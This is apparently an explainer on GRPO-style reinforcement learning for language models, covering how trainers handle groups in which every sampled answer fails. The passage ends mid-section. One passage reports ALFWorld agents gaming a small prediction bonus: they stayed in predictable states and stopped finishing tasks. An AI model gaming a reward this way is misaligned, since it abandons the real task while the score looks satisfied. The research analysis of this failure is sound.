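# Should training pause reward optimization when no sampled behavior is acceptable?

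## How group-based training turns rewards into updates

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it act, scoring what it did, and making the higher-scoring actions more likely. Large language models usually go through this stage after they have learned to predict text and follow instructions. The model answers a prompt, the answer is scored, and the training program (the trainer, from here on) slightly adjusts the model's parameters. After many rounds, the model tends to get better at whatever the score measures. Developers use this method to teach models mathematics, programming, and multi-step work such as searching the web.

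Group-based training relies on the model sometimes getting something right. Suppose it writes eight answers to a hard problem and all eight are bad. The trainer could discard them, reinforce the one that came closest, or discourage all eight. People who design training algorithms disagree about which option is best, and the situation is much more common than it sounds.

### Sampling, scoring, reinforcing

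The model being trained is usually called the policy, because it defines a probability distribution over possible answers to any given prompt. A rollout is one answer sampled from that distribution. For an agent that works in steps, a rollout is the whole run, including every search and click.

Scores come from either a verifier or a judge. A verifier is a program that checks an answer against a fixed criterion, for example by comparing the final number with a known result or running a test suite. Most verifiers return 1 or 0. Where no exact check exists, as with an essay or a piece of advice, developers use a judge, which is a model that scores answers. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the common design, a language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number for the whole answer. An answer counts as a failure if its reward is below a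 threshold called the acceptability bar. A right-or-wrong verifier already defines this bar, but someone has to choose it for a judge. A prompt's pass rate is the probability that a single rollout meets the bar.

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) divides one training step into six stages. The trainer picks a batch of prompts, samples several rollouts for each, scores them, converts the scores into weights, computes a loss from those weights, and updates the model. Sampling takes most of the time, since the model writes its answers one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A prompt that yields eight useless rollouts still uses that time, because scoring happens only after sampling.

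The mathematics behind the update is short. Write $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ for the probability that the policy, with parameters $\theta$, gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $R(x,y)$ for the reward. The goal is to raise the expected reward

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R(x,y)\big].$$

The trainer can't differentiate the reward, because a test suite has no slope. It can differentiate the policy's own probabilities, though, and since $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, the gradient of the whole expectation becomes

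$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

This is the policy gradient. The term $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the direction in parameter space that makes answer $y$ more likely. The algorithm therefore samples some answers, multiplies each answer's direction by its reward, averages the results, and takes a small step. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calls the algorithm by its old name, REINFORCE, and says its main drawback is high variance, meaning the gradient estimate changes a lot from one batch to the next.

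### Why the trainer subtracts a baseline

If a judge's scores all fall between 70 and 80, every reward is positive, so the basic update pushes up the probability of every sampled answer, the poor ones nearly as hard as the good ones. Over a huge number of samples, the better answers still gain probability at the expense of the worse ones, because probabilities must sum to one. With only eight samples, however, the differences between the pushes are mostly noise.

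The remedy is to subtract a number from each reward before using it. That number is the baseline, $b(x)$, and what remains is the advantage:

$$A(x,y)=R(x,y)-b(x).$$

A positive advantage makes the answer more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. It may look as if this changes the goal of training, but it doesn't. Averaged over the policy's own answers, the direction $\nabla\log\pi$ comes to zero:

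$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta 1=0.$$

Subtracting a baseline from the reward doesn't change the expected gradient, provided the baseline doesn't depend on the particular answer, because the baseline multiplies the gradient of the answer's log-probability, which averages to zero under the policy. A well-chosen baseline also reduces the gradient's variance. The natural choice is the policy's expected reward on the prompt. The advantage, which is the reward minus the baseline, then measures how much better an answer did than the policy's average on that prompt.

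Much of the disagreement about bad samples arises because an answer can beat the average for its prompt and still be terrible.

### GRPO and the group of eight

Trainers used to estimate the baseline with a second neural network, typically about as large as the policy, and they had to train that network too. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) dropped it. The paper introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, in which the trainer samples a group of $G$ rollouts for the same prompt and takes the group's own mean reward as the baseline. It then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a step known as normalization:

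$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

The original run sampled 64 answers per question, but groups of 8 or 16 are now more common. Using the group mean saves memory, and Verma stresses that comparing rollouts from the same prompt also cancels out the prompt's difficulty. The formula has hardly changed since the original run. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Multimodal Reasoning with Evidence-Ablated Negatives*, still compute advantages this way to train models that reason about images.

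The group mean includes the reward of the answer being evaluated, so it isn't quite independent of that answer. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that this is harmless because subtracting the full mean is the same as subtracting the mean of the other $G-1$ rewards and multiplying the difference by $(G-1)/G$, a constant that the learning rate can absorb.

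The full objective has two more parts. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) writes it as

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(\rho_iA_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_i,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big].$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the answer's probability under the current policy divided by its probability when the trainer sampled it. The clip removes the incentive to move that ratio outside a narrow band, often about 20% either way, so that no single batch changes the policy too much. The last term, the KL penalty, measures how far the policy has drifted from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the starting model, and pulls it back regardless of the reward.

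If one answer in a group of eight is right, the rewards are one 1 and seven 0s, so the mean is 0.125. The variance is $0.125\times0.875\approx0.109$ and the standard deviation is about 0.331. The right answer gets an advantage of $0.875/0.331=+2.65$, and each wrong answer gets $-0.125/0.331=-0.38$, so the eight advantages sum to zero. (These figures use the population standard deviation, which divides by eight. Code that divides by seven gives +2.47 and −0.35.) *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (Yoo, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form for $k$ right answers in a group of $G$. Each right answer gets $\sqrt{(G-k)/k}$ and each wrong one gets $-\sqrt{k/(G-k)}$, so the rarer outcome always carries the larger weight.

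If all eight answers are wrong, every reward is 0, so the mean and every advantage are also 0. The wrong answers are not penalized, because an advantage of 0 contributes nothing to the update.

Bay and Yearick tie the two examples together with what they call the group-standard-deviation identity. For right-or-wrong rewards, the whole reward-driven update from one group is

$$g=\sigma\,(\bar s_+-\bar s_-),\qquad \sigma=\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G},$$

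where $\bar s_+$ is the average of $\nabla\log\pi$ over the right answers and $\bar s_-$ the average over the wrong ones. The proof is a substitution. The right answers have advantage $(G-k)/(G\sigma)$ and the wrong ones $-k/(G\sigma)$; putting these into the average leaves a factor of $k(G-k)/(G^2\sigma)$, which is just $\sigma$ again. So the update points from the wrong answers towards the right ones, and the standard deviation of the rewards sets its strength. For one success in eight that strength is 0.33. It peaks at 0.5 for an even split and drops to zero when the group is unanimous. Without normalization the strength would be $\sigma^2$, or 0.11 against 0.25, so GRPO's division gives the lone success relatively more pull than it would otherwise have. The identity covers the first update after sampling and leaves out the clip and the KL penalty.

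### Three situations that look like one

If no sampled behavior in a group is acceptable, a right-or-wrong verifier gives every sample the same reward of zero. Graded scores can vary among failures, so two such groups can be very different mathematically.

In a tied group, all rollouts received the same reward (many papers call this a zero-variance group). In a near-tied group, the rewards differ, but by no more than the scoring error. In an all-fail group, no rollout reaches the acceptability bar. An all-fail group can also be tied or near-tied, but a tied group can consist entirely of perfect answers.

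Suppose GRPO samples eight rollouts for a prompt. A judge scores each from 0 to 1, and an answer needs at least 0.7 to be acceptable. When the judge rescores the same answer, the score varies by about 0.02. Seven of the rollouts score 0.20, and only the eighth's score changes from case to case.

| Score of the eighth rollout | Kind of group | Its advantage | Advantage of each of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
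| 0.20 | tied, all-fail | 0 | 0 |
| 0.21 | near-tied, all-fail | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 0.50 | all-fail, clear difference | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 0.90 | one success | +2.65 | −0.38 |

The last three rows give identical results because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the rewards. A gap of 0.01 that is probably noise produces the same push as a gap of 0.70 between failure and success. The formula also doesn't include the acceptability bar. If the trainer only subtracted the mean, the eighth rollout would get 0.009, 0.26 and 0.61 in those three rows. These values are proportional to the reward gaps, but the best of eight failures would still get a positive value.

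How strongly a near-tie moves the model can depend on the small constant that most implementations add to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Yoo and colleagues use one millionth, which is far too small to change anything in the table. A constant of 0.01 would cut the +2.65 in the near-tied row to about 0.66. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026), a paper on training agents to operate phone screens, describes the case where the spread of rewards is so small that the constant dominates the denominator and the advantages shrink towards zero.

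Rollouts in a group that all fail can still receive clearly different rewards when the reward measures more than the final outcome. *RLVP* (2026) deals with agents that may all miss the goal while some also commit a specific, checkable violation. Penalising that violation gives different rewards to rollouts that would tie on outcome alone. Verma uses partial credit, so a near miss earns more than a wild guess even though both are wrong. Verma also warns that a graded reward offers more ways to raise the score without getting more answers right.

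### What can still move the model when a group ties

In a tied group, the advantage formula becomes zero divided by zero. *Stable-MM-R1* (2026) notes that the advantages then either vanish or become numerically unstable, depending on the implementation. *ExTra* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) follows the standard convention of setting them to zero. Every answer's direction then has zero weight, so there is no reward gradient.

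That is not quite the same as no update. The KL penalty never looks at the reward, and its effect follows from the formula in *DeepSeekMath*, which estimates the penalty for each token as

$$\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-1.$$

Differentiate this, combine it with the reward term, and the weight on each token's $\nabla\log\pi$ comes out (before any clipping) as

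$$A_i+\beta\left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-1\right).$$

When $A_i$ is zero, the second part of the weight remains. In the original run, $\beta=0.04$. With that value, if the reference model gives a token a probability of 0.50 and the policy's probability has fallen to 0.25, the weight is +0.04 and the update makes the token more likely. If the policy's probability has instead risen from 0.25 to 0.50, the weight is −0.02 and the token becomes less likely. The term is zero at the first step because the policy and the reference are identical. Later, each tied group moves the policy back towards where it started. This effect is small compared with that of an advantage of 2.65, but nothing within that group counteracts it.

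Some trainers also add an entropy term, which favours spreading probability over more answers, again without regard to reward. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) compared the size of the gradient from the reward with that from the KL and entropy terms in agents that act over several turns. They sorted prompts into six equal buckets by the variance of their rewards. The reward gradient grew steadily with variance, while the gradient from the KL and entropy terms stayed flat. The terms that ignore reward therefore supplied a far larger share of the update in the lowest bucket than in the others. Some reward gradient remained even near zero variance, but it carried almost no useful signal, as one would expect when rewards within a group are nearly tied.

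The effect of pausing on a tied group depends on what the trainer would otherwise do with it. Yoo and colleagues turned off the KL penalty and dropped tied groups from the batch, so these groups contributed nothing in their runs. In any run with neither a KL penalty nor an entropy term, a tied group already produces no update, even without an explicit pause.

### How often every answer fails

If a prompt has pass rate $p$ and the rollouts are independent, all $G$ of them fail with probability $(1-p)^G$. At a pass rate of 5%, a group of eight contains no success 66% of the time. This falls to 44% with sixteen rollouts and 4% with sixty-four. At a pass rate of 1%, a group of sixty-four still contains no success 53% of the time.

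Yoo and colleagues counted what happens in real runs. They trained three sizes of Qwen3-Base, an openly released model family, on about 40,000 mathematics problems with groups of eight, and averaged the results over the first 200 steps. They also tested the untrained models, and a larger one, on 5,000 of the problems.

| Model size (parameters) | All eight wrong before training | All eight wrong, steps 0–200 | All eight right, steps 0–200 | Mixed, steps 0–200 |
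|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 74% | 61% | 5% | 34% |
| 1.7 billion | 63% | 47% | 9% | 44% |
| 4 billion | 50% | 30% | 21% | 49% |
| 8 billion | 38% | – | – | – |

All-wrong groups become rarer as the models grow. The share of mixed groups rises by much less than the all-wrong share falls, from 34% to 49%, because all-right groups also become more common. The 4-billion-parameter model still got no reward signal from about half of its groups.

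These are small models, but larger ones can have the same problem because developers give stronger models harder tasks. Verma describes training a 32-billion-parameter model on hard competition mathematics, with zero reward on 70% of its steps. Verma thought the run was broken and had already written the order to stop it, but the model was learning steadily from the remaining steps. How often a group fails depends on how hard the prompts are for the model, so a high failure rate alone doesn't show that something is wrong with a run.

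Bay and Yearick studied a broader pool, the 215,608 problems in the Big-Math collection, using solve rates from 64 attempts per problem by the 8-billion-parameter model Llama 3.1. They calculated that 44% of groups of eight attempts would tie, with either all correct or all incorrect, compared with 32% of groups of sixteen and 17% of groups of sixty-four. More sampling would not have removed all the ties, since the model solved 4.0% of the problems in none of its 64 attempts and 7.2% in all of them.

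The share of tied groups is, on its own, a poor measure of how often a model fails, especially late in training, because it counts groups that are entirely correct as well as groups that are entirely wrong. *DiffGate* (2026) found that all-fail groups were most frequent at the start of training and became rarer as the model improved. *EP-GRPO* (2026) logged 16,882 steps of a standard GRPO run on the MATH problem set, with groups of eight, and found ties in 59% of them. The rate rose from 54% early on to 62% late. These findings can both be true because entirely correct groups become more common as a model masters its prompts. Bay and Yearick saw this in a simulated run of 6,000 prompts, where the tied share kept rising because more groups were entirely correct.

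Ties also appear to lower final accuracy. *DiffGate* retrained a GRPO model with groups of four instead of sixteen, which makes ties more common, and accuracy fell by an average of 1.9 points across four settings. Part of that drop may come from a noisier baseline, since the mean of four rewards varies more than the mean of sixteen.

### Five things a trainer can do

Faced with a group in which nothing is acceptable, a trainer has roughly five options.

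1. It can skip the update and take nothing from the group, as the GRPO variant DAPO does with every tied group.
2. It can shrink the update, keeping the group but scaling down its push when the reward differences look too small to mean much.
3. It can use the relative differences, reinforcing the least bad answer and pushing down the rest.
4. It can penalise every answer, by measuring each one against a fixed standard instead of the group's own mean.
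5. It can seek a better sample before updating, for instance by drawing more rollouts or, as Hu and colleagues do, by restarting from a promising half-finished attempt.

A gate is a rule that skips or shrinks the update from a group that fails some test. A tied group has no relative differences to learn from, so plain GRPO in effect already skips the reward part of the update. In an all-fail group with differing scores, all five options are available, and running plain GRPO with no special rule means choosing the one that reinforces the least bad answer.

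## The case for skipping or shrinking the update

Scores within a group can differ because the answers differ or because the scoring is imprecise. If imprecision explains most of the difference, the trainer updates the model in a more or less random direction, and GRPO makes that update as large as it would for a real success. This is the strongest argument for a gate, and it follows from the advantage formula.

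### Why a near-tie moves the model as much as a success

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) gives the derivation for judges with graded scores. Write each reward as

$$r_i=f_i+\varepsilon_i,$$

where $f_i$ is the true quality of answer $i$ and $\varepsilon_i$ is the scoring error, which averages zero and has variance $\tau^2$. If the error has nothing to do with quality, the rewards in a group have a variance of about $\operatorname{Var}(f)+\tau^2$, and the normalized advantage is

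$$A_i\approx\frac{(f_i-\bar f)+(\varepsilon_i-\bar\varepsilon)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(f)+\tau^2}}.$$

When the answers are nearly equal in quality, the numerator and denominator of the advantage are both small. Leaving aside the small constant that prevents division by zero, the squared advantages in a group of $G$ always add up to $G$ unless all the rewards are identical, so the overall size of the advantages doesn't shrink with the spread in rewards. In a group of two, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out, normalization keeps only the sign of the difference, so the better-scored answer gets +1 and the other gets −1 regardless of the size of the gap.

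Suppose a judge scores answers out of 10 and an acceptable answer needs a 7. Seven answers score 2.0 and the eighth scores 2.1. The eighth answer gets an advantage of +2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38, the same as if one answer had succeeded and seven had failed. Without division by the standard deviation, the advantages would be +0.0875 and −0.0125, about a thirtieth of the size. If the judge had rescored the same answers and given the 2.1 to a different one, that answer would have received the +2.65.

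*Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) states that no advantage in a group of $G$ can exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$, which is 2.65 for a group of eight. So the advantage can't explode as the group's standard deviation approaches zero, at least when the standard deviation comes from the same rewards. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) warn of such an explosion in *REINFORCE++*, and it is the usual complaint about normalization. The near-tie in the example is already at the maximum. The problem is that the advantage stays this large even when the rewards barely differ.

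### How much of the push is noise

Suppose a judge whose error has a standard deviation of 0.1 scores two groups. True quality has a standard deviation of 1 in the clear group and 0.03 in the near-tied group. Scoring error makes up about 1% of the reward variance in the clear group and 92% in the near-tied one, yet after normalization both groups' advantages are the same size on average. Without division by the standard deviation, the near-tied group's advantages would be roughly a tenth the size of the clear group's.

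In an appendix to *RAGEN-2*, Wang and colleagues give a lower bound on the error of the normalized gradient:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\hat g(x)-g(x)\big\|^2\;\ge\;\frac{1}{G}\cdot\frac{\tau^2(x)}{\mathrm{RV}(x)}\cdot\mathbb{E}\,\|s\|^2.$$

On the left, $\hat g(x)$ is the gradient that the trainer estimates from $G$ rollouts on prompt $x$, and $g(x)$ is the average that this estimate would approach over endless resampling. The left side as a whole is the expected squared distance between them. On the right, $\tau^2(x)$ is the variance of the scoring error, and $\mathrm{RV}(x)$ is the variance of the observed rewards on that prompt. The vector $s$ is $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, the direction that makes an answer more likely, and $\mathbb{E}\|s\|^2$ is its average squared length. (The paper writes $K$ for $G$ and $\sigma^2$ for $\tau^2$.)

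Wang and colleagues describe this floor as rising in proportion to $1/\mathrm{RV}$. It does, but only up to a point. Observed rewards include the scoring error, so $\mathrm{RV}=\operatorname{Var}(f)+\tau^2$ can't fall below $\tau^2$, and the fraction $\tau^2/\mathrm{RV}$ can't exceed 1. That fraction is simply the share of the spread that is noise, 0.01 and 0.92 in the two groups above. As the answers become more alike, the noise floor levels off while the signal keeps shrinking. The paper bounds the signal with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and applying the same argument to true quality alone gives

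$$\frac{\text{signal}}{\text{noise}}\;\le\;\sqrt{G}\cdot\frac{\operatorname{sd}(f)}{\tau}.$$

With eight rollouts, the ceiling is about 28 for the clear group and 0.85 for the near-tied one, so even in the best case the near-tied group's update contains more noise than signal.

Rescaling a group's advantages multiplies signal and noise by the same factor, so it doesn't change the group's signal-to-noise ratio. It only changes the group's weight relative to the others in the batch. A gate therefore can't make a near-tied group more informative, but it can keep that group's noise from overwhelming the signal from more informative groups.

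Errors that average zero cancel only partly over a long run. Wang and colleagues analyze an idealized run of pure noise, in which the expected squared distance from the starting parameters after $T$ steps is $\eta^2Tv$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $v$ is the average squared size of one noisy update. The distance grows with the square root of $T$, so a hundred times as many steps move the parameters about ten times as far, in no particular direction.

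Skipping also has a drawback, because the trainer averages over fewer groups. If the kept groups have independent noise variances $v_i$, the squared error of their average is $\sum_i v_i/n^2$, where $n$ is the number kept. When a gate removes half of the batch, the average becomes more accurate only if the discarded groups had more than three times the noise variance of the rest. The average also now estimates the gradient on prompts that passed the gate instead of on all prompts, a bias that Wang and colleagues note.

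### When the small difference is systematic

A small scoring difference that always points the same way is more dangerous than random error, because it doesn't cancel at all. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) trained agents on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, with a reward of 10 for finishing the task and 0 for failing. The agents also received a small reward for improving their predictions of what they would observe next, scaled by a coefficient $\lambda$ of 0.1.

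In an all-fail group, that small term was almost the only thing separating one rollout from another. Write $s_i$ here for rollout $i$'s total prediction score before scaling. Ignoring a small penalty for invalid actions, the advantage becomes

$$A_i=\frac{\lambda s_i-\lambda\bar s}{\operatorname{sd}(\lambda s)}=\frac{s_i-\bar s}{\operatorname{sd}(s)},$$

and $\lambda$ has disappeared. Making the bonus smaller should therefore change nothing, short of making it zero or so small that something else dominates. Wang tried 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, and all three runs ended with success rates of 0% or 1%, compared with 49.5% for ordinary GRPO without the bonus. The agents had learned to stay in situations that they could predict perfectly, and they stopped finishing tasks. More failures meant more all-fail groups, which gave the bonus still more influence.

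Removing only the division brought success back to 51.6%. A run with neither the division nor the bonus reached 52.6%, so the bonus did not measurably help. When Wang replaced the predictions with random values of matching variance, success finished at 23.4%, well below the other two runs, but did not collapse completely. This fits the distinction between noise and a small reward that the model can learn to exploit. Most of these comparisons rest on one run each, but a gap between 1% and 50% is hard to attribute to luck.

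The setup was unusually prone to amplification because the code pooled rewards from every step of every rollout, up to 200 values at a time. This raises the maximum for a single advantage from 1.5, for a group of four, to about 14. Wang measured advantages between 5 and 9 in all-fail groups.

### Dropping exact ties and requiring a minimum spread

The mildest way to skip an update is DAPO's rule of dropping groups whose samples all receive the same reward. Bay and Yearick show that dropping these groups, dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards as GRPO does, and removing that division are all operations on that standard deviation.

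With a right-or-wrong verifier, dropping groups whose rewards are all equal is nearly enough, because any remaining group contains a success. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, prove that in groups of eight with such rewards, the scaling factor for one mixed group can be at most 1.51 times that for another. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) found a smaller gap in practice. Among groups that passed the filter, the average factor differed by only 17% between very hard and easy prompts. How often a group passed mattered far more, with 2.14 steps per run for the hard prompts and 5.26 for the easy ones.

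Graded rewards have no such floor. Li and colleagues trained models to recommend films, books and music, and one version of their reward was the share of human respondents who had named a title. Suppose 40 people answered a request, and only one generated list included a title that any of them had named. If just one person had named that title, normalization would still give the list the same advantage as if all 40 had. One run with this reward diverged after about 850 steps. Another, on a different model and with list length controlled, trained normally, so Li and colleagues treat the fortyfold amplification as a worst case. Dropping groups whose scores are all exactly tied wouldn't prevent this amplification, and it wouldn't exclude the group with seven scores of 2.0 and one of 2.1.

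A minimum spread can. Fanucci and El Hassani (2026), in *Gumbel Substitution*, trained a 9-billion-parameter model on rollouts from a network of independent operators, and they skipped any group of 16 whose rewards had a standard deviation below 0.24. They call the threshold provisional. One success in 16 gives

$$\frac{\sqrt{1\times15}}{16}=0.242,$$

so with purely right-or-wrong rewards, every mixed group passes and the gate does exactly what dropping ties does. The number only bites when rewards take other values. If half of the answers score 0.2 and half score 0.6, the standard deviation is 0.20 and the trainer skips the group, although the difference could be perfectly real. Fanucci and El Hassani also subtract up to 0.1 from very long answers. A lone success that loses the full 0.1, among 15 unpenalized failures, has a spread of 0.218 and fails the gate too.

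The threshold also has to change with the group size. In a group of 32, one success gives a standard deviation of 0.174, so a threshold of 0.24 would discard every group with a single right answer.

For a judge, the natural basis for the threshold is the judge's own error, $\tau$. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the scores of eight equally good answers will have a standard deviation above $1.33\tau$ only about 5% of the time. With an error of 0.1, that suggests a threshold of about 0.13. This would exclude most groups whose scores differ only because of noise, but it would also discard some small differences that are real.

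Wang and colleagues describe relative thresholds instead. One version ranks prompts by reward variance and keeps the highest until they account for a chosen share of the batch's total variance. Another keeps every prompt whose variance is at least a chosen fraction of the largest in the batch. These rules need no estimate of the judge's error, but they still keep some prompts when every group in the batch is near-tied and none is worth keeping.

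### Dividing by the batch's spread

A trainer can also shrink the updates from near-tied groups without setting a cutoff. In the version of REINFORCE++ for grouped rollouts, Hu and colleagues subtract each group's mean, as GRPO does, but then normalize with the mean and standard deviation of the whole batch, typically 1,024 rollouts or more. A near-tied group hardly affects the batch's standard deviation, so its small differences stay small. Li and colleagues show that a group's share of the total squared advantage then matches its share of the reward variance. GRPO instead gives every mixed group an equal share.

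Several developers have adopted some form of this. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) lists Mistral's Magistral among the systems that normalize in two steps, first within the group and then across the batch.

On competition mathematics with Python tools, Hu and colleagues report an average accuracy of 24.1% for their method and 22.6% for GRPO, but they also changed the KL penalty, so the gain may not all come from normalization. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) made a cleaner comparison on Qwen3 base models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, keeping the group mean and changing only the source of the standard deviation, and found that the batch's standard deviation did better. Li and colleagues, however, found that with their right-or-wrong reward, the group's standard deviation beat the batch's by 0.69 points on a 2-billion-parameter model and made no clear difference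 at 4 or 9 billion.

The spread of rewards across a whole batch can also collapse. When *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* trained a model on easy problems, the model's results soon became nearly uniform. The standard deviation of rewards across the batch fell, and dividing by it made training unstable. Removing the division fixed the instability, but it made little difference on hard problems, where rewards stayed varied.

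### Removing the division

Dr. GRPO, introduced in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), subtracts the group's mean reward but doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation. Dividing gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always or nearly never gets right. Dr. GRPO was designed to avoid this effect, which the paper calls a difficulty bias, rather than to handle noisy judges. It also stops dividing each answer's loss by its length. The paper tested both changes together, so its main result, much shorter wrong answers at similar accuracy, provides little evidence about the effect of removing the standard deviation alone.

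If the noise argument is right, removing the division should help when scores are graded and imprecise, and matter little when they are exact. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* reports this pattern. With scores from a learned reward model, dropping the division from GRPO raised the win rate from 57.0% to 61.2% on AlpacaEval, a test of general instructions, and from 61.1% to 68.1% on creative writing. The change had little effect with right-or-wrong mathematics rewards.

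Other results are consistent with this, but the effects are small. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to express its uncertainty accurately, and dropping the division raised its score by an average of 0.06. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) tested Dr. GRPO on grade-school mathematics with a model of about 1 billion parameters. Accuracy improved by 0.3 and 1.8 percentage points in two runs, which is about the size of the chance variation between runs.

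Removing the division has a drawback when the verifier is reliable. The division gives extra weight to rare successes on hard questions, and with a reliable verifier those successes are real and may be exactly what the trainer wants to amplify. Bay and Yearick calculate that on Big-Math, the division raises the share of the gradient going to extremely easy or hard prompts from 13.9% to 24.7%. In their simulated run, GRPO kept improving on the hardest prompts, where Dr. GRPO stalled. Without the division, the size of the update also depends on the units of the reward, so switching from a 0–1 scale to a 0–10 scale changes the balance between the reward and any KL penalty.

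### Weighting by estimated noise

Shen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Think-Answer Mismatch in LLM Reasoning Through Noise-Aware Advantage Reweighting*, put the error rate into the formula itself. They worry about right-or-wrong rewards that misjudge the reasoning, as when a flawed argument lands on the correct number. Their method, S-GRPO, assumes that each reward has the same probability $p$ of being flipped. If the observed share of successes is $\bar r$, the estimated true share is

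$$t=\frac{\bar r-p}{1-2p},$$

limited to the range from 0 to 1. S-GRPO then multiplies all of the group's normalized advantages by the weight that brings them closest, in expected squared error, to the advantages that error-free rewards would have given. Apart from small constants, that weight is

$$w^*=(1-2p)\sqrt{\frac{t(1-t)}{\bar r(1-\bar r)}},$$

which is the correlation between the observed and the true rewards.

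For groups of eight and an assumed error rate of $p=0.15$, the weight is 0.70 for four successes, 0.68 for three and 0.57 for two. A single success gets zero weight because a model that always fails would appear to succeed once in 38% of groups through error alone. By symmetry, a single failure also gets zero weight. The cutoff depends heavily on the assumed error rate, and at $p=0.10$ a single success has a weight of 0.42.

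Shen and colleagues tested this by flipping rewards at random. With 10% of rewards flipped, GRPO learned more slowly than S-GRPO, and with 20% flipped it made no real progress in 100 steps while S-GRPO kept improving. Without added noise, S-GRPO averaged 49.7% on four mathematics benchmarks with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, compared with 47.3% for Dr. GRPO and 46.3% for GRPO. Shen and colleagues report similar gains over Dr. GRPO on two larger models, but they took the Dr. GRPO scores for those models from earlier work instead of rerunning the method.

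The formula is for right-or-wrong rewards, but the same least-squares reasoning extends to graded ones. The weight would be $\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(f)/(\operatorname{Var}(f)+\tau^2)}$, which is about 0.995 for the clear group described earlier and 0.29 for the near-tied one. Having the judge score some answers twice could provide the needed estimate of $\tau$.

### A wide spread is not an acceptable answer

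None of these rules checks whether any answer was good enough. A judge might give seven answers 2.0 and the eighth 5.0, with the bar still at 7. The difference is far too large to be noise, so the group passes any sensible spread test. The trainer then reinforces a failing answer, whereas an acceptability gate would skip the group. The table shows the eighth answer's advantage under each rule, assuming a batch standard deviation of 1.5.

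| Rule | Eighth scores 2.1 | Eighth scores 5.0 | Eighth scores 9.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO, or dropping exact ties | +2.65 | +2.65 | +2.65 |
| Minimum spread of 0.13 | 0 | +2.65 | +2.65 |
| Dividing by the batch's spread | +0.06 | +1.75 | +4.08 |
| No division | +0.09 | +2.63 | +6.13 |
| Skipping groups with no score of 7 or more | 0 | 0 | +2.65 |

The two ideas differ on the group in the middle column. The case for a spread test rests on measurement error, which accounts for hardly any of a three-point gap. Skipping that group would instead require arguing that the model shouldn't learn from failures even when the trainer can rank them reliably.

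Wang tried an acceptability gate on the ALFWorld agents, dropping every group in which every sample failed but keeping the division and the prediction bonus. This prevented the collapse, but success ended at 39.6%, about ten points below ordinary GRPO and twelve below the run that only removed the division. The gate discarded between 23% and 77% of the samples at each step, and the bonus could still distort the remaining groups.

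A gate can also cover just one part of the reward. *TRCA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains agents on long tasks with a right-or-wrong final result and separate rewards for individual steps. When no rollout in a group succeeds, it sets the advantage from the final result to zero but keeps training on the step rewards. Early in training, a small model had no successes in 85.6% of groups, so skipping those groups entirely would have left little to learn from. Human annotators and a model judge found that 72.2% of the actions in failed runs still carried useful information, such as a valid move or measurable progress.

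## The case for learning from the least bad answer

Plain GRPO reinforces the best answer in a group even when every answer fails, and some researchers think it should. Training aims to raise the expected reward, and a policy that replaces terrible answers with mediocre ones has a higher expected reward, even if none of its answers is acceptable yet. *CoRPO* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the opposite principle, that a failed answer should never get a positive advantage.

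Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, give the fullest defence of the relative update. Their method trains a model to reason during pretraining, the stage at which it learns to predict ordinary text. Before predicting the next token, the model writes a short chain of reasoning, which they call a thought. The reward for a thought $c$ compares two probabilities for the token that actually came next:

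$$r(c)=\log\frac{q(c)}{q_0}.$$

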